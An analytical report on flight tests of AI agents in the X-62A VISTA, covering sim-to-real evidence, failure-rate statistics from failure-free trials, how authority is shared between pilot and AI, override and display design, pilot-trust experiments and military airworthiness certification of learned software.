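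To use simulation as evidence for a limit, engineers need to measure the difference between simulated and real flight in the units of the limit. Suppose a simulated aircraft always stays at least 500 feet above the floor, and comparisons with real flights show that its altitude is never wrong by more than 300 feet over a complete manoeuvre. The real aircraft should then stay at least 200 feet above the floor, as long as the comparisons included manoeuvres as extreme as those the agent will fly. Replaying a flight's recorded commands in the simulator isn't enough for these comparisons, because a small difference in altitude may lead the agent to give a different command.

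Lockheed Martin says students at the Test Pilot School gave feedback on algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. Publishing those measurements would make the company's claim of "robust" transfer much easier to judge.

### The first flights in December 2022

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while ACE agents practised dogfighting against simulated aircraft. The ACE agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The weapons were also simulated. Because no real opponent was in the air, a badly judged turn could not cause a collision with one.

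The laboratory says the agents stayed within real airspace boundaries, so geofences were among the first limits they had to meet on the real aircraft. It does not say how close the agents came to those boundaries or whether the X-62A's safety trips activated.

Lockheed Martin said in February 2023 that AI had flown the VISTA X-62 for more than 17 hours, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). Even if nothing went wrong, 17 hours is too short to rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of about one every six hours, based on a simple calculation of the kind explained below.

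### The dogfights of 2023

The programme resumed flying in April 2023, and in September the X-62A spent two weeks dogfighting a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the course of them. The Department of Defense dates these flights from December 2022 to September 2023. The 21 probably include at least some of the 12 flights of December 2022, so adding the two numbers would count those flights twice.

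Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that 21 flights took place before the dogfights and that the aircraft flew at Mach 2. The official total is more likely to be right, and the Mach 2 figure probably comes from mistaking the aircraft's closing speed for their individual speeds. Officials said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose passes. Two fighters flying towards each other at 600 miles per hour each would close at that speed.

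The test team made the dogfights harder in stages, with the agent flying defensively first, then offensively, and finally nose-to-nose. In a defensive start, the agent mostly has to turn away from an opponent behind it, and the human pilot, who can see both aircraft, largely controls the distance between them. In a nose-to-nose pass, either aircraft can cause a collision. This order let the team see how the agents handled the aircraft before depending on them to keep clear of another jet. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that some fights also began with the X-62A at a disadvantage.

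Shield AI lists two conditions for a "knock-it-off", the call that ends a practice fight: descending below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The closest reported distance between aircraft was 2,000 feet. But at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would cross the 1,000-foot margin above the minimum in about 0.6 seconds, so the safety of the pass depended mostly on both aircraft already being on paths that would not collide.

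### Interventions, violations and faults

According to Kohler's official account, the test pilots never needed to use the safety switch in the dogfights. This is encouraging, because two pilots were aboard to watch for problems and could disengage the agent. Defense News reports more broadly that the pilots never had to take over flying.

A statement about the pilots' switch does not cover automatic disengagements by the X-62A's safety trips. Bill Gray, a safety pilot on this programme, described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, but he may have been describing trips from other flights. Neither he nor the Air Force has said how many trips occurred during the dogfights, and that number would be more useful than the number of pilot interventions.

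DARPA also said that the AI did not violate the training rules that codify pilots' safety and ethical norms, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports a similar claim from a DARPA video. The rules covered flight-envelope limits, collision avoidance, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. DARPA's claim would be stronger if the agency had listed the rules in numerical form and shown how close the agents came to breaking each one.

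Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority for its agents. This is a development goal, so it does not contradict DARPA's claim about the flights. But "near-zero" is much less exact than the company's targets for combat performance, which include a kill rate above 90 percent in offensive fights and a death rate below 10 percent in defensive ones. Safety needs a numerical target at least as much as combat performance does.

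None of the organisations has reported a code fault in flight. The 100,000 changed lines may include new functions and adjustments as well as repairs, so they cannot be used as a count of faults. Hefron and Colonel Valpiani declined to say who won the dogfights, citing national security. That secrecy is understandable, but the number of safety trips would reveal much less about the agents' tactics than the results would.

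### HAVE REMY and HAVE HEAT

HAVE REMY tested at least five of its agents on the X-62A in about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then manoeuvred against a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent escaped, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded a safety parameter. The crew then took over the controls.

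Exceeding a safety parameter was therefore one of three planned ways for a run to end. With more than 100 test points, the team must know how often this happened, but neither the developer nor the school has published the number. Neither has published the evasion rate, which would be hard to interpret because some scenarios gave the agent no chance of escaping. The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to find out whether agents could move from simulation to flight, and all agreed that the agents had.

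In April 2026, HAVE HEAT made testing harder by adding a real sensor and a real target. The X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 in eight flights. Ron Fehlen, who heads Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said the tests showed that the company's AI can complete the step from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". Nobody outside the programme can check the claim of reliability without knowing the number of attempts.

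| Campaign | Published | Missing from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12 flights, agents from ACE and AACO | Number of test points, safety trips, distance from airspace boundaries |
| ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 flights, over 100,000 changed lines, no use of the safety switch in the dogfights | Number of dogfights, who won, safety trips, number of software versions |
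| HAVE REMY, 2025 | Over 100 test points, about six flights, at least five agents | Evasion rate, how many runs exceeded a safety parameter |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 27 intercepts, eight flights | Number of attempts, definition of success, safety trips |

The public accounts also contain little about the conditions that test teams excluded, and they list no limits on weather, fuel, sun angle or the opponent's manoeuvres. Shield AI's account does give a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, so its agents' dogfights provide no evidence about fighting close to the ground. None of the accounts of the four campaigns mentions live weapons or an opponent trying to deceive the aircraft's sensors.

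### What failure-free trials can show

A run of successes limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, engineers look for the p at which that chance is only 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Singletary and colleagues reported that Guardrails passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore about 19 percent, since a system that failed in 19 percent of trials would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all 14. A system that failed in 5 percent of trials would pass all 14 about half the time.

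For larger numbers, the bound is close to 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to more than 4,700 trials. At the pace of the Guardrails tests, which fitted 14 test points into five flights, 3,000 trials would take more than 1,000 flights.

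A reader needs to know how many attempts the team made to bound the failure rate from HAVE HEAT's 27 successful intercepts. If every attempt succeeded, the bound would be 10.5 percent. If three of 30 attempts failed, it would be about 24 percent.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Test points on the same flight share weather, crew, software and sensor calibration, so a hidden problem may affect all of them or none. If all test points on a flight always succeeded or failed together, the Guardrails tests would amount to five trials instead of 14, and the bound would rise to 45 percent. The correct bound is probably between that and the one for 14 independent trials.

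Besides running enough trials, a test programme has to cover the conditions in which crews will use the system. If an agent fails only when it starts below 5,000 feet, no number of successful fights above 10,000 feet will reveal the problem.

On the other hand, the formula can understate good evidence because it ignores how severe the tests were. In the Guardrails tests, pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, and a system that survives 14 such attempts is probably more reliable than one that survives 14 ordinary flights. The formula also ignores margins. Fourteen runs that all stay 500 feet above a floor are stronger evidence than 14 that clear it by 5 feet, although engineers need further assumptions to turn those distances into a failure rate.

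### Software that changes between flights

The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the same system, which was rarely true on the X-62A. Developers could fix an agent after one flight and fly the new version the same day. Edwards Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* gives a turnaround of as little as 14 hours for updated agents, and the Air Force Research Laboratory describes updates and new flights "within hours". Defense News reports that the team sometimes loaded adapted software while the jet was in the air. ACE's 100,000 changed lines of code average nearly 5,000 per flight.

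Suppose a team flies ten versions of an agent through ten test points each and sees no failures. The 100 combined successes give an upper bound of about 3 percent on the average failure rate of the ten versions. The latest version, which the team wants to use, has passed only ten test points, so the bound on its failure rate is about 26 percent. If the latest change made it fail in 20 percent of trials, the team would still have an 11 percent chance of seeing no failures in ten test points.

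If an agent breaks a limit in its eighth trial and engineers fix the cause, the seven earlier successes are poor evidence that the repaired version has no other faults, because they came from software that had this one. Discarding the failure and still counting the successes is therefore a mistake, though engineers may be tempted to do it. The earlier successes are even weaker evidence if the agent is retrained, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair.

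Engineers can keep earlier evidence if they can show that a change could not have affected the result. For example, they do not need to repeat tests of the display after changing a program that has no data path to it. If they have measured how the simulator differs from the aircraft, they can also rerun every earlier scenario in the simulator with the new version, and fly again only those in which it behaves differently from the old one.

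Evidence is much easier to accumulate for parts that don't change. The X-62A's safety trips have hardly changed since the late 1990s, so each successful trip adds to the evidence that they work, whichever agent caused it. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trip system has allowed it to update agents and fly them again within hours.

The same approach would be very slow for an agent. HAVE REMY completed about 17 test points per flight, which was unusually efficient. At that rate, 3,000 trials would take about 180 flights, or about seven years at ACE's pace of 21 flights in ten months. The developers could not retrain the agent during that time.

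## How pilot and AI share authority in the cockpit

When developers keep retraining an agent, no version of it accumulates thousands of failure-free trials, so test teams rely partly on the pilot to catch its mistakes. Whether the pilot can catch them depends on which tasks the AI performs, what it does if the pilot does not respond, and how much time and information the pilot has.

### Levels, contracts and plays

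One way to divide the work between pilot and AI is a scale of automation levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

A scale like this is useful for comparing designs but describes a fighter poorly. The radar may search by itself, while the agent flies when the pilot allows it and the missiles launch only when the pilot presses a button, so no single level describes the whole aircraft. A pilot who had to choose one level for everything would get too much automation for the missiles or too little for the radar.

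A British scheme sets the level separately for each task. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe it as part of the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project, which studied computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. The scheme's name is PACT, for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. The pilot agrees a "contract" with the automation for each task, usually while planning the mission, at one of six levels:

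| Level | Name | What the computer does | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | No action |
| 1 | At Call | Advises when the pilot asks | No action |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises without being asked | No action |
| 3 | In Support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | No action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Announces an action and carries it out unless the pilot revokes it | The action goes ahead |
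| 5 | Automatic | Acts, although the pilot can interrupt | The action goes ahead |

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because the pilot's silence counts as refusal at level 3 and as permission at level 4. This is roughly the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop", but PACT applies it to a named task.

Levels can also change in flight. The pilot can change them by voice, on a touch screen or with switches on the stick and throttle, and the computer can change them under rules the pilot agreed to beforehand. For example, chaff release (dropping strips that confuse an enemy radar) might start at level 5. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the level can fall to 4, 2 or 0 under the contract, but not to 3 or 1. A tester can check every one of these changes, but the pilot has to remember them during a fight. Ten tasks with three possible levels each have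 59,049 combinations, which is too many for anyone to keep track of.

Plays reduce this burden by grouping tasks. A play is a named plan, like those in a sports team's playbook, that settles in advance who does what. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) redefines a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations for particular tasks. The paper argues that delegation requires the person and the automation to share one hierarchy of tasks, so that an instruction means the same thing to both. A pilot who calls "defend left" might authorise a turn, jamming and chaff together. The pilot could also add a prohibition, such as "stay south of the river", which would be an operational limit for as long as the play lasts.

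In simulations of controlling several uncrewed vehicles, operators who used plays had a lower workload and reacted faster than those who gave more detailed commands. Plays work less well when none fits the situation. The pilot may call the closest one and not notice that part of it is wrong. Plays are compatible with contracts. A play can set a PACT level for each of its tasks, and Taylor and colleagues already allow for grouping tasks this way.

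### One mission under PACT

Taylor and colleagues work through a fictional mission in which a pilot has attacked an airfield and is flying alone at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground. Two missile sites appear, and a missile explodes nearby, causing a fuel leak. Their storyboard does not assign levels for searching with the radar, dropping a radar track or releasing weapons, so those three rows of the table are invented.

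| Task | Level | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation after the fuel leak | 2 | The computer proposes two routes and recommends one, and the pilot chooses | Storyboard |
| Radar search | 5 | The computer decides where to look, and the pilot can interrupt | Invented |
| Dropping a radar track the pilot selected | 3 | The computer asks first | Invented |
| Jamming and other electronic countermeasures | 3, later 4 | At first the pilot authorises them, and later they start unless the pilot objects | Storyboard |
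| Evasive manoeuvre | 3, later 2 | At first the computer can fly it with permission, and later it only advises | Storyboard |
| Weapon release | 0 | Only the pilot's button can start a release | Invented |

After the leak, the software infers from the pilot's gaze and other signs that the pilot is overloaded. It raises its authority over countermeasures from level 3 to level 4, but lowers its authority over the evasive manoeuvre from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. A single level for the whole aircraft could not represent both changes at once.

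The storyboard is also inconsistent. Early in the escape, the computer releases flares and begins an evasive manoeuvre at level 5, but the text later gives level 3 as the planned setting for both. This may be only a drafting error, but with the same mismatch in a real aircraft, a pilot who expects a request for permission could instead get a violent automatic turn 200 feet above the ground. Engineers would need a program to compare the contracts with each other and with what the cockpit displays.

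Weapon release needs a maximum level of automation as well as an assigned level. At level 3, the computer could propose a shot and fire after the pilot agreed, which might still satisfy a rule requiring consent. At level 4, the pilot's inaction would count as consent, even if the pilot was unconscious or looking elsewhere. The storyboard's rules raise the automation of some tasks when the pilot seems impaired, so engineers would have to exclude weapon release from every such rule.

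A Royal Air Force test pilot flew the missile and re-routing parts of the storyboard repeatedly, and the project held its final demonstration in March 2001. This shows that a skilled pilot can operate the scheme, but showing that pilots make fewer mistakes with it would require a comparison with an ordinary cockpit.

### Legal, physical and practical authority

A contract establishes who has the right to decide. Pilots also need a control that works, and enough time and information to make a sensible choice. Legal authority, the physical ability to intervene and the practical ability to judge can come apart:

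| Situation | Right to decide | Means to intervene | Ability to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route in the PACT storyboard | Pilot | Pilot accepts or rejects each route | Good, with maps and details on request |
| ARTUµ dividing the U-2's radar time | Given to the software | None | Irrelevant without an override |
| F-16 student unconscious in a dive | Pilot | Stick within reach | None |
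| Firing on a Project Overwatch identification | Pilot | Pilot can hold fire | Poor without a second source |
| X-62A passing another jet at close range | Safety pilot | Disengage switch | About a second |

Each gap has a different remedy. A new regulation can give a pilot the right to take over, and engineers can add a switch for doing so, but neither helps a pilot who cannot tell whether the AI is wrong. Official statements that "the pilot can always take over" usually cover only the first two columns.

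### Two thousand feet at 1,200 miles per hour

The X-62A's mock dogfights show how small the practical part of a pilot's authority can be. Kohler reports that the aircraft made nose-to-nose passes 2,000 feet apart at 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably their closing speed.

A later flight supports that reading. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride* reports that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour, and that it and another jet came within 1,000 feet of each other. Two jets meeting head-on at 550 miles per hour close at about 1,100. If the 1,000-foot figure is exact, the jets were closer than the distance at which Shield AI says a practice fight should end.

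At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft cover the last 2,000 feet in 1.14 seconds. Suppose they are heading straight at each other and the safety pilot takes over. If a is the sideways acceleration, t the time remaining and d the delay before the turn takes effect, the aircraft moves sideways by

y = ½a(t − d)²

At 5 g, and with no time allowed for rolling into the turn, this gives:

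| Delay | Sideways movement before the aircraft meet |
|---|---|
| None | 104 feet |
| 0.25 seconds | 63 feet |
| 0.5 seconds | 33 feet |
| 1 second | Less than 2 feet |

A pilot who notices the problem, decides and moves the stick within half a second, which is very fast for an unexpected event, would shift an F-16 by about one wingspan, or 33 feet, in 1.14 seconds. In the same time, an agent like the one Pope and colleagues built for simulated dogfights, which acts 50 times a second, would issue about 57 commands.

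In the earlier minimum-separation example, the aircraft has to begin turning about 4,400 feet away to miss by 500 feet. If the pilot needs two seconds to recognise the danger and respond, they have to start deciding at about 7,900 feet, when a dangerous pass may look much like a normal one. A pilot who waited for certainty would intervene too late, but intervening whenever there was doubt would end many safe passes.

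An automatic monitor also fails if it waits until 2,000 feet, since even an instant reaction gains only 104 feet. Its advantage is that it can use almost all of the distance between 7,900 and 4,400 feet if it receives the other aircraft's position. Test teams therefore need several safeguards, including flight paths offset from the start, a minimum separation, a monitor to enforce it and an opponent who will break off. The safety pilot is better at catching slower problems, such as an agent drifting towards the edge of the test area.

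The 1.14 seconds is a worst case. Public accounts do not describe the aircraft's relative flight paths, and if those paths were already 2,000 feet apart, the aircraft would have passed safely without any action. The pilots may therefore not have needed the safety switch in the dogfights, so the fact that none of them used it is poor evidence that it would have worked at the closest point.

### When the pilot should be able to override a safety system

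A pilot should always be able to take control from an agent, immediately and without giving a reason. It is harder to decide whether the pilot should also be able to override an automatic recovery or a filter that is protecting the aircraft. Its sensors may have failed, or the pilot may see a parachute that it cannot detect. But it may also be intervening because the pilot is wrong.

Pilots can be wrong without feeling any doubt. Spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion, contributed to 20.2 percent of the U.S. Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000 and killed 60 people, according to figures that Taylor and colleagues cite. They consider it most dangerous when the pilot is unaware of it. A disoriented pilot who feels level may fight a correct automatic recovery, so ordinary pressure on the stick is a bad way to cancel one. A separate switch that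 the pilot has to hold down makes the override deliberate, and protection returns when the pilot lets go.

An override may also be meaningless if the pilot has too little time to use it. In Taylor and colleagues' worst case, the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the ground, 18 degrees nose-down and banked 145 degrees, and the automatic recovery is at level 4, so the pilot can revoke it. Suppose the aircraft is still flying at 450 knots in the direction of its nose, rolls at 90 degrees per second and then pulls 5 g. The roll uses about 380 feet and the pull-out about 220. The aircraft would descend through the remaining 400 feet in 1.7 seconds, so the computer can't wait long for an objection after announcing the recovery. It has to start at once and let the pilot interrupt, which is level 5.

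When an agent is flying, overriding the monitor should also disengage the agent. Otherwise, a single mistaken press would leave the agent flying without the protection that justified using it. Because limits differ in importance, the pilot should be able to release one without releasing the others. For example, it is sensible to leave a test area to avoid a collision, but the aircraft still needs protection against hitting the ground.

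### Experiments on reliance and handovers

Over-reliance means accepting automation's output when one should not, as when a pilot accepts a wrong "hostile" label. Public experiments that test whether fighter pilots would reject such errors from a combat identification model are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from US Army aviators doing simpler tasks in a basic simulator.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators. In each of four trials, the aviators did several tasks at once, including keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Automation was available for every task and was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent reliable in others. The researchers compared the aviators' reported trust in the automation with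 how they used it.

Neither the aviators' general attitude to automation nor the trust they reported after a trial predicted how much they used it. But with only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a weaker link could have gone unnoticed. Even so, an air force should not take a questionnaire as proof that its pilots will question an AI.

The aviators followed the automation's prompts more often when their workload was higher, although using the automation did not make the work feel easier. Following more prompts when busy may be sensible, because busy people benefit most from help, and the aviators' scores rose by about one point for every 10 percent more time with automation engaged. In combat, though, it would mean that pilots accept the most advice when they are least able to check it. The experiment did not establish whether the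 aviators also accepted more wrong advice under high workload. Estimating how many false "hostile" labels would lead to a shot requires knowing how often pilots accept wrong advice.

A second Army experiment examined how control should pass between pilot and automation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 qualified aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Software estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate was too high, the software either offered to automate a task and did so only if the aviator accepted (a "voluntary" handoff), or took over a task without an offer (a "forced" one). The display either showed the automation's state and reasons ("transparent") or showed much less ("opaque"). Each aviator tried all four combinations.

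Voluntary handoffs helped the aviators keep their understanding of the situation, with a very large effect (η² = 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also helped the aviators better match their reliance on the automation to its performance. Surprisingly, the transparent display increased workload, and the aviators understood the situation better with the opaque one. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and a sparse display, with explanations available when the pilot wants them.

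These results support PACT's level 3 over level 4 for tasks that can wait. They don't settle what to do in an emergency, when a forced handoff may save a pilot who cannot respond. They also concern handing tasks to automation, whereas a safety pilot mostly has to take tasks back. That requires noticing the need, working out what the aircraft is doing and then acting, and a simulator with coloured lights and fuel tanks cannot show how long this takes in a 5 g turn. An air force that wants to specify a takeover time will have to measure it in the aircraft or a realistic simulator, with agent failures that the pilots do not expect. The requirement should then use the slow responses, such as the slowest 5 percent, because a time based on the average would be too short for about half of the pilots.

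### Trust in automatic recovery and in dogfighting agents

Pilots were initially wary of systems that could take control from them. When British researchers discussed a "safety net" for incapacitated pilots, operators gave it guarded acceptance, and Taylor and colleagues reported that the need to override the pilot "proved hard to sell". Automatic ground collision avoidance later overcame much of this resistance in the F-16. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) attributes test pilots' trust to few nuisance activations, a recovery that resembles what a pilot would fly, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. As a case study, it explains the pilots' reasons but does not measure how much each one mattered.

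A dogfighting agent has none of these advantages yet. Its manoeuvres may look strange to a pilot, and it flies for minutes at a time, whereas a ground-collision recovery lasts seconds. DARPA's ACE programme therefore tried to measure trust during flight. At the University of Iowa, pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer with sensors recording their physical responses. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*, software combined these data with the pilots' actions to estimate trust, and the next step was to compare that trust with what the agent could do.

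*Automating Flight Control* reports that the agent generated commands for the L-29 and a safety pilot carried them out. This made the flights safer, but a participant who knows that a person is moving the controls may be partly trusting that person. The setup therefore provides weaker evidence of how closely pilots would watch an agent with direct control.

The most recent published result is in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which DARPA partly funded through ACE. Participants in a real aircraft performed other combat tasks while agents appeared to fly it through air combat manoeuvres. Smith and Schnell recorded eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust, with and without a system that helped participants divide their attention. Performance and trust were higher with the system, and workload was lower.

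Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In a related experiment funded by the Test Pilot School, nine evaluation pilots monitored an agent in nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers found possible signs of trust in how often pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked across to check it, and how hard they were working. But the researchers could not yet say whether a given pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

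Counting disengagements alone would not answer that question. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 10 of 100 runs, and two pilots each intervene in 10 runs. One pilot may have caught nine of the errors and the other only one. Researchers need to introduce known errors and record which ones each pilot catches. Trust also changes with experience, so one measurement isn't enough. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, and criticises models that treat trust as fixed.

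Trust can also spread from one function to another without good reason. KSL reports that after about an hour in the X-62A, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, although he added that there would always be human oversight. His flight demonstrated manoeuvring against a known opponent, but it provided almost no evidence about whether the software could tell an enemy from an airliner.

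### What the display must show

The pilot first needs to know who is controlling each function. The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people, is a warning from civil aviation. Investigators thought the crew had probably selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same control set both, depending on the mode. In an AI-equipped fighter, the display should show whether the pilot, the agent or a safety filter is commanding the flight controls, the throttle and the radar, with a separate indication for each instead of a single "AI on" light.

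It should also show what will happen next. The Cognitive Cockpit's display showed each task's current PACT level and the levels it could change to. Before releasing chaff at level 4, the computer announced "About to chaff", and afterwards it confirmed "Chaff deployed". The first message gives the pilot a chance to object, and the second keeps the pilot from assuming that a failed action succeeded. Messages had five degrees of prominence, from background information to a compelling warning, so that a route suggestion would not compete for attention with a warning about an incoming missile.

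The AI should show the pilot the source of each recommendation and its confidence in it. For an identification, the source means the sensors that produced it, because two labels from the same antenna are not independent evidence. The confidence should apply to the particular case. In a 2006 simulator study of aircraft icing, a civil problem, McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots calibrated their trust better when a decision aid continually updated its confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. The confidence also has to be correct, or displaying it will make over-reliance worse.

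The pilot needs to know why the filter intervened. Otherwise, the pilot may mistake a correct recovery for a fault and fight it. In the Guardrails flights, the filter already calculated the margin to each limit and the backup's share of the command, so a display could show something like "FENCE, 80%" with an arrow pointing away from the fence. If an agent is also flying, the message should identify whether the agent or the filter is turning the aircraft, because the pilot might want to disengage one and keep the other.

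Every addition to a display takes attention, as Vogl and colleagues' transparent display showed. One solution is to keep the mode always visible, show a reason in two or three words when something intervenes, and leave the rest until the pilot asks. In the PACT storyboard, for example, the display shows "Reduced pilot capacity" when the pilot asks why the levels changed. Engineers can test such a display by freezing a simulator at random moments, blanking the screens and asking the pilot who is controlling the throttle, where the last identification came from, and why the aircraft is turning.

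### Supervising uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit

Air forces also want pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. A pilot could not steer each one by hand, so designers have pilots delegate. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* describes "task-based guidance", in which the pilot gives each aircraft a high-level task and its own software works out how to perform it.

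The pilot does less steering and more checking. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human-machine teams* describes a simulator experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots watched four uncrewed aircraft for errors. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable aircraft. If each check takes three seconds, a pilot supervising four such aircraft and an AI agent in their own jet can check each only every 15 seconds, even with no other work. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers nearly two nautical miles in that time.

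Distance also weakens the pilot's physical ability to intervene, because every command, including one from the cockpit's disengage switch, depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. The contract for each uncrewed aircraft therefore has to state what the aircraft will do when the link fails, including which tasks it must stop.

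## Airworthiness approval and certification of learned software

Officials must approve any division of work between pilot and AI before a crew flies with it. A combat aircraft needs several approvals, usually from different people, and a model can have one without the others.

### Four approvals

| Approval | What it covers | US Air Force | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flight | One configuration and a list of test points | Airworthiness engineers issue a flight release, and test commanders approve the plan | Military permit to fly | Military permit to fly |
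| Airworthiness for service | Use by any qualified crew, for years | Technical Airworthiness Authority | The Military Aviation Authority certifies the type, and the operating service issues a Release to Service | The military aviation authority issues a type certificate |
| Weapons safety | Accidental arming, release or explosion | Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, with the SEEK EAGLE office for carriage and release | A review panel for ordnance, munitions and explosives | FMV, the procurement agency, with an expert advisory group |
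| Operational test | Whether ordinary crews can do the mission | The service's operational test centre, with Pentagon oversight of major programmes | The RAF's Air and Space Warfare Centre | The armed forces |

The US Navy and Army have their own authorities. Operational test differs from the other three permissions because it results in a report. However, major US programmes generally cannot legally begin full-rate production until the Pentagon's test director has reported.

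The "low risk" rating that Bill Gray described to The Air Current supports a test-flight approval for the X-62A's agents, but it does not show that a squadron could use them without the X-62A's special equipment and crew. Project Overwatch's flight shows only that somebody cleared an F-35 to carry the model for a test. The Centaur flights used simulated weapons, so they are not evidence of a weapons-safety approval.

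Sweden's approval process resembles those of several other European countries because they all draw on the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which national authorities wrote together through the European Defence Agency (EDA). These rules are binding only once a country adopts them into its own regulations. The EDA therefore cannot approve an AI for the Gripen, and one country's approval is not automatically valid in another.

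### How severity and control set the amount of checking

US programmes use the Pentagon's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, to help decide how thoroughly to check software. Engineers first rate the worst credible result of a hazard. A death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million is "catastrophic". For most equipment, they then estimate how likely the accident is. Failure rates for individual software functions are very hard to estimate, so for software they consider how much control it has instead.

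The two ratings together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, notes that software with a lower index needs more checking.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can safely intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
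| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
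| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything hazardous | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. Code analysis is not required at index 2, and neither code nor design analysis is required at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing. If a team leaves the index 1 tasks unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Under Pentagon policy, the service's top acquisition official must accept a high risk, while a programme manager can accept a medium one.

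**An advisory identification model.** If a learned model labels an airliner hostile and the pilot fires on it, the severity is catastrophic because people die. The standard defines a mishap as an event causing "unintentional" death, and this case should count because the pilot did not mean to shoot an airliner, even though the shot was deliberate. Excluding such cases would leave out the model's most serious hazard.

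The control category depends on the rest of the cockpit. If the pilot also has a transponder check and a controller with a separate radar, category 3 is reasonable and the index is 2. If the pilot must respond to the display immediately, category 2 fits better and the index is 1. Category 4, "influential", would relax the index to 3, but it is hard to defend even though the model controls nothing, because that category is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible consequences.

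A pilot with several minutes to decide but no second source fits none of the categories well. Category 3 requires independent safeguards, which are missing here, and category 2 covers cases where the pilot must act at once. The cautious choice is category 2. Telling pilots to double-check the label would not solve the problem, because the standard ranks training and procedures last among ways to reduce risk and discourages relying on them alone when an accident could kill.

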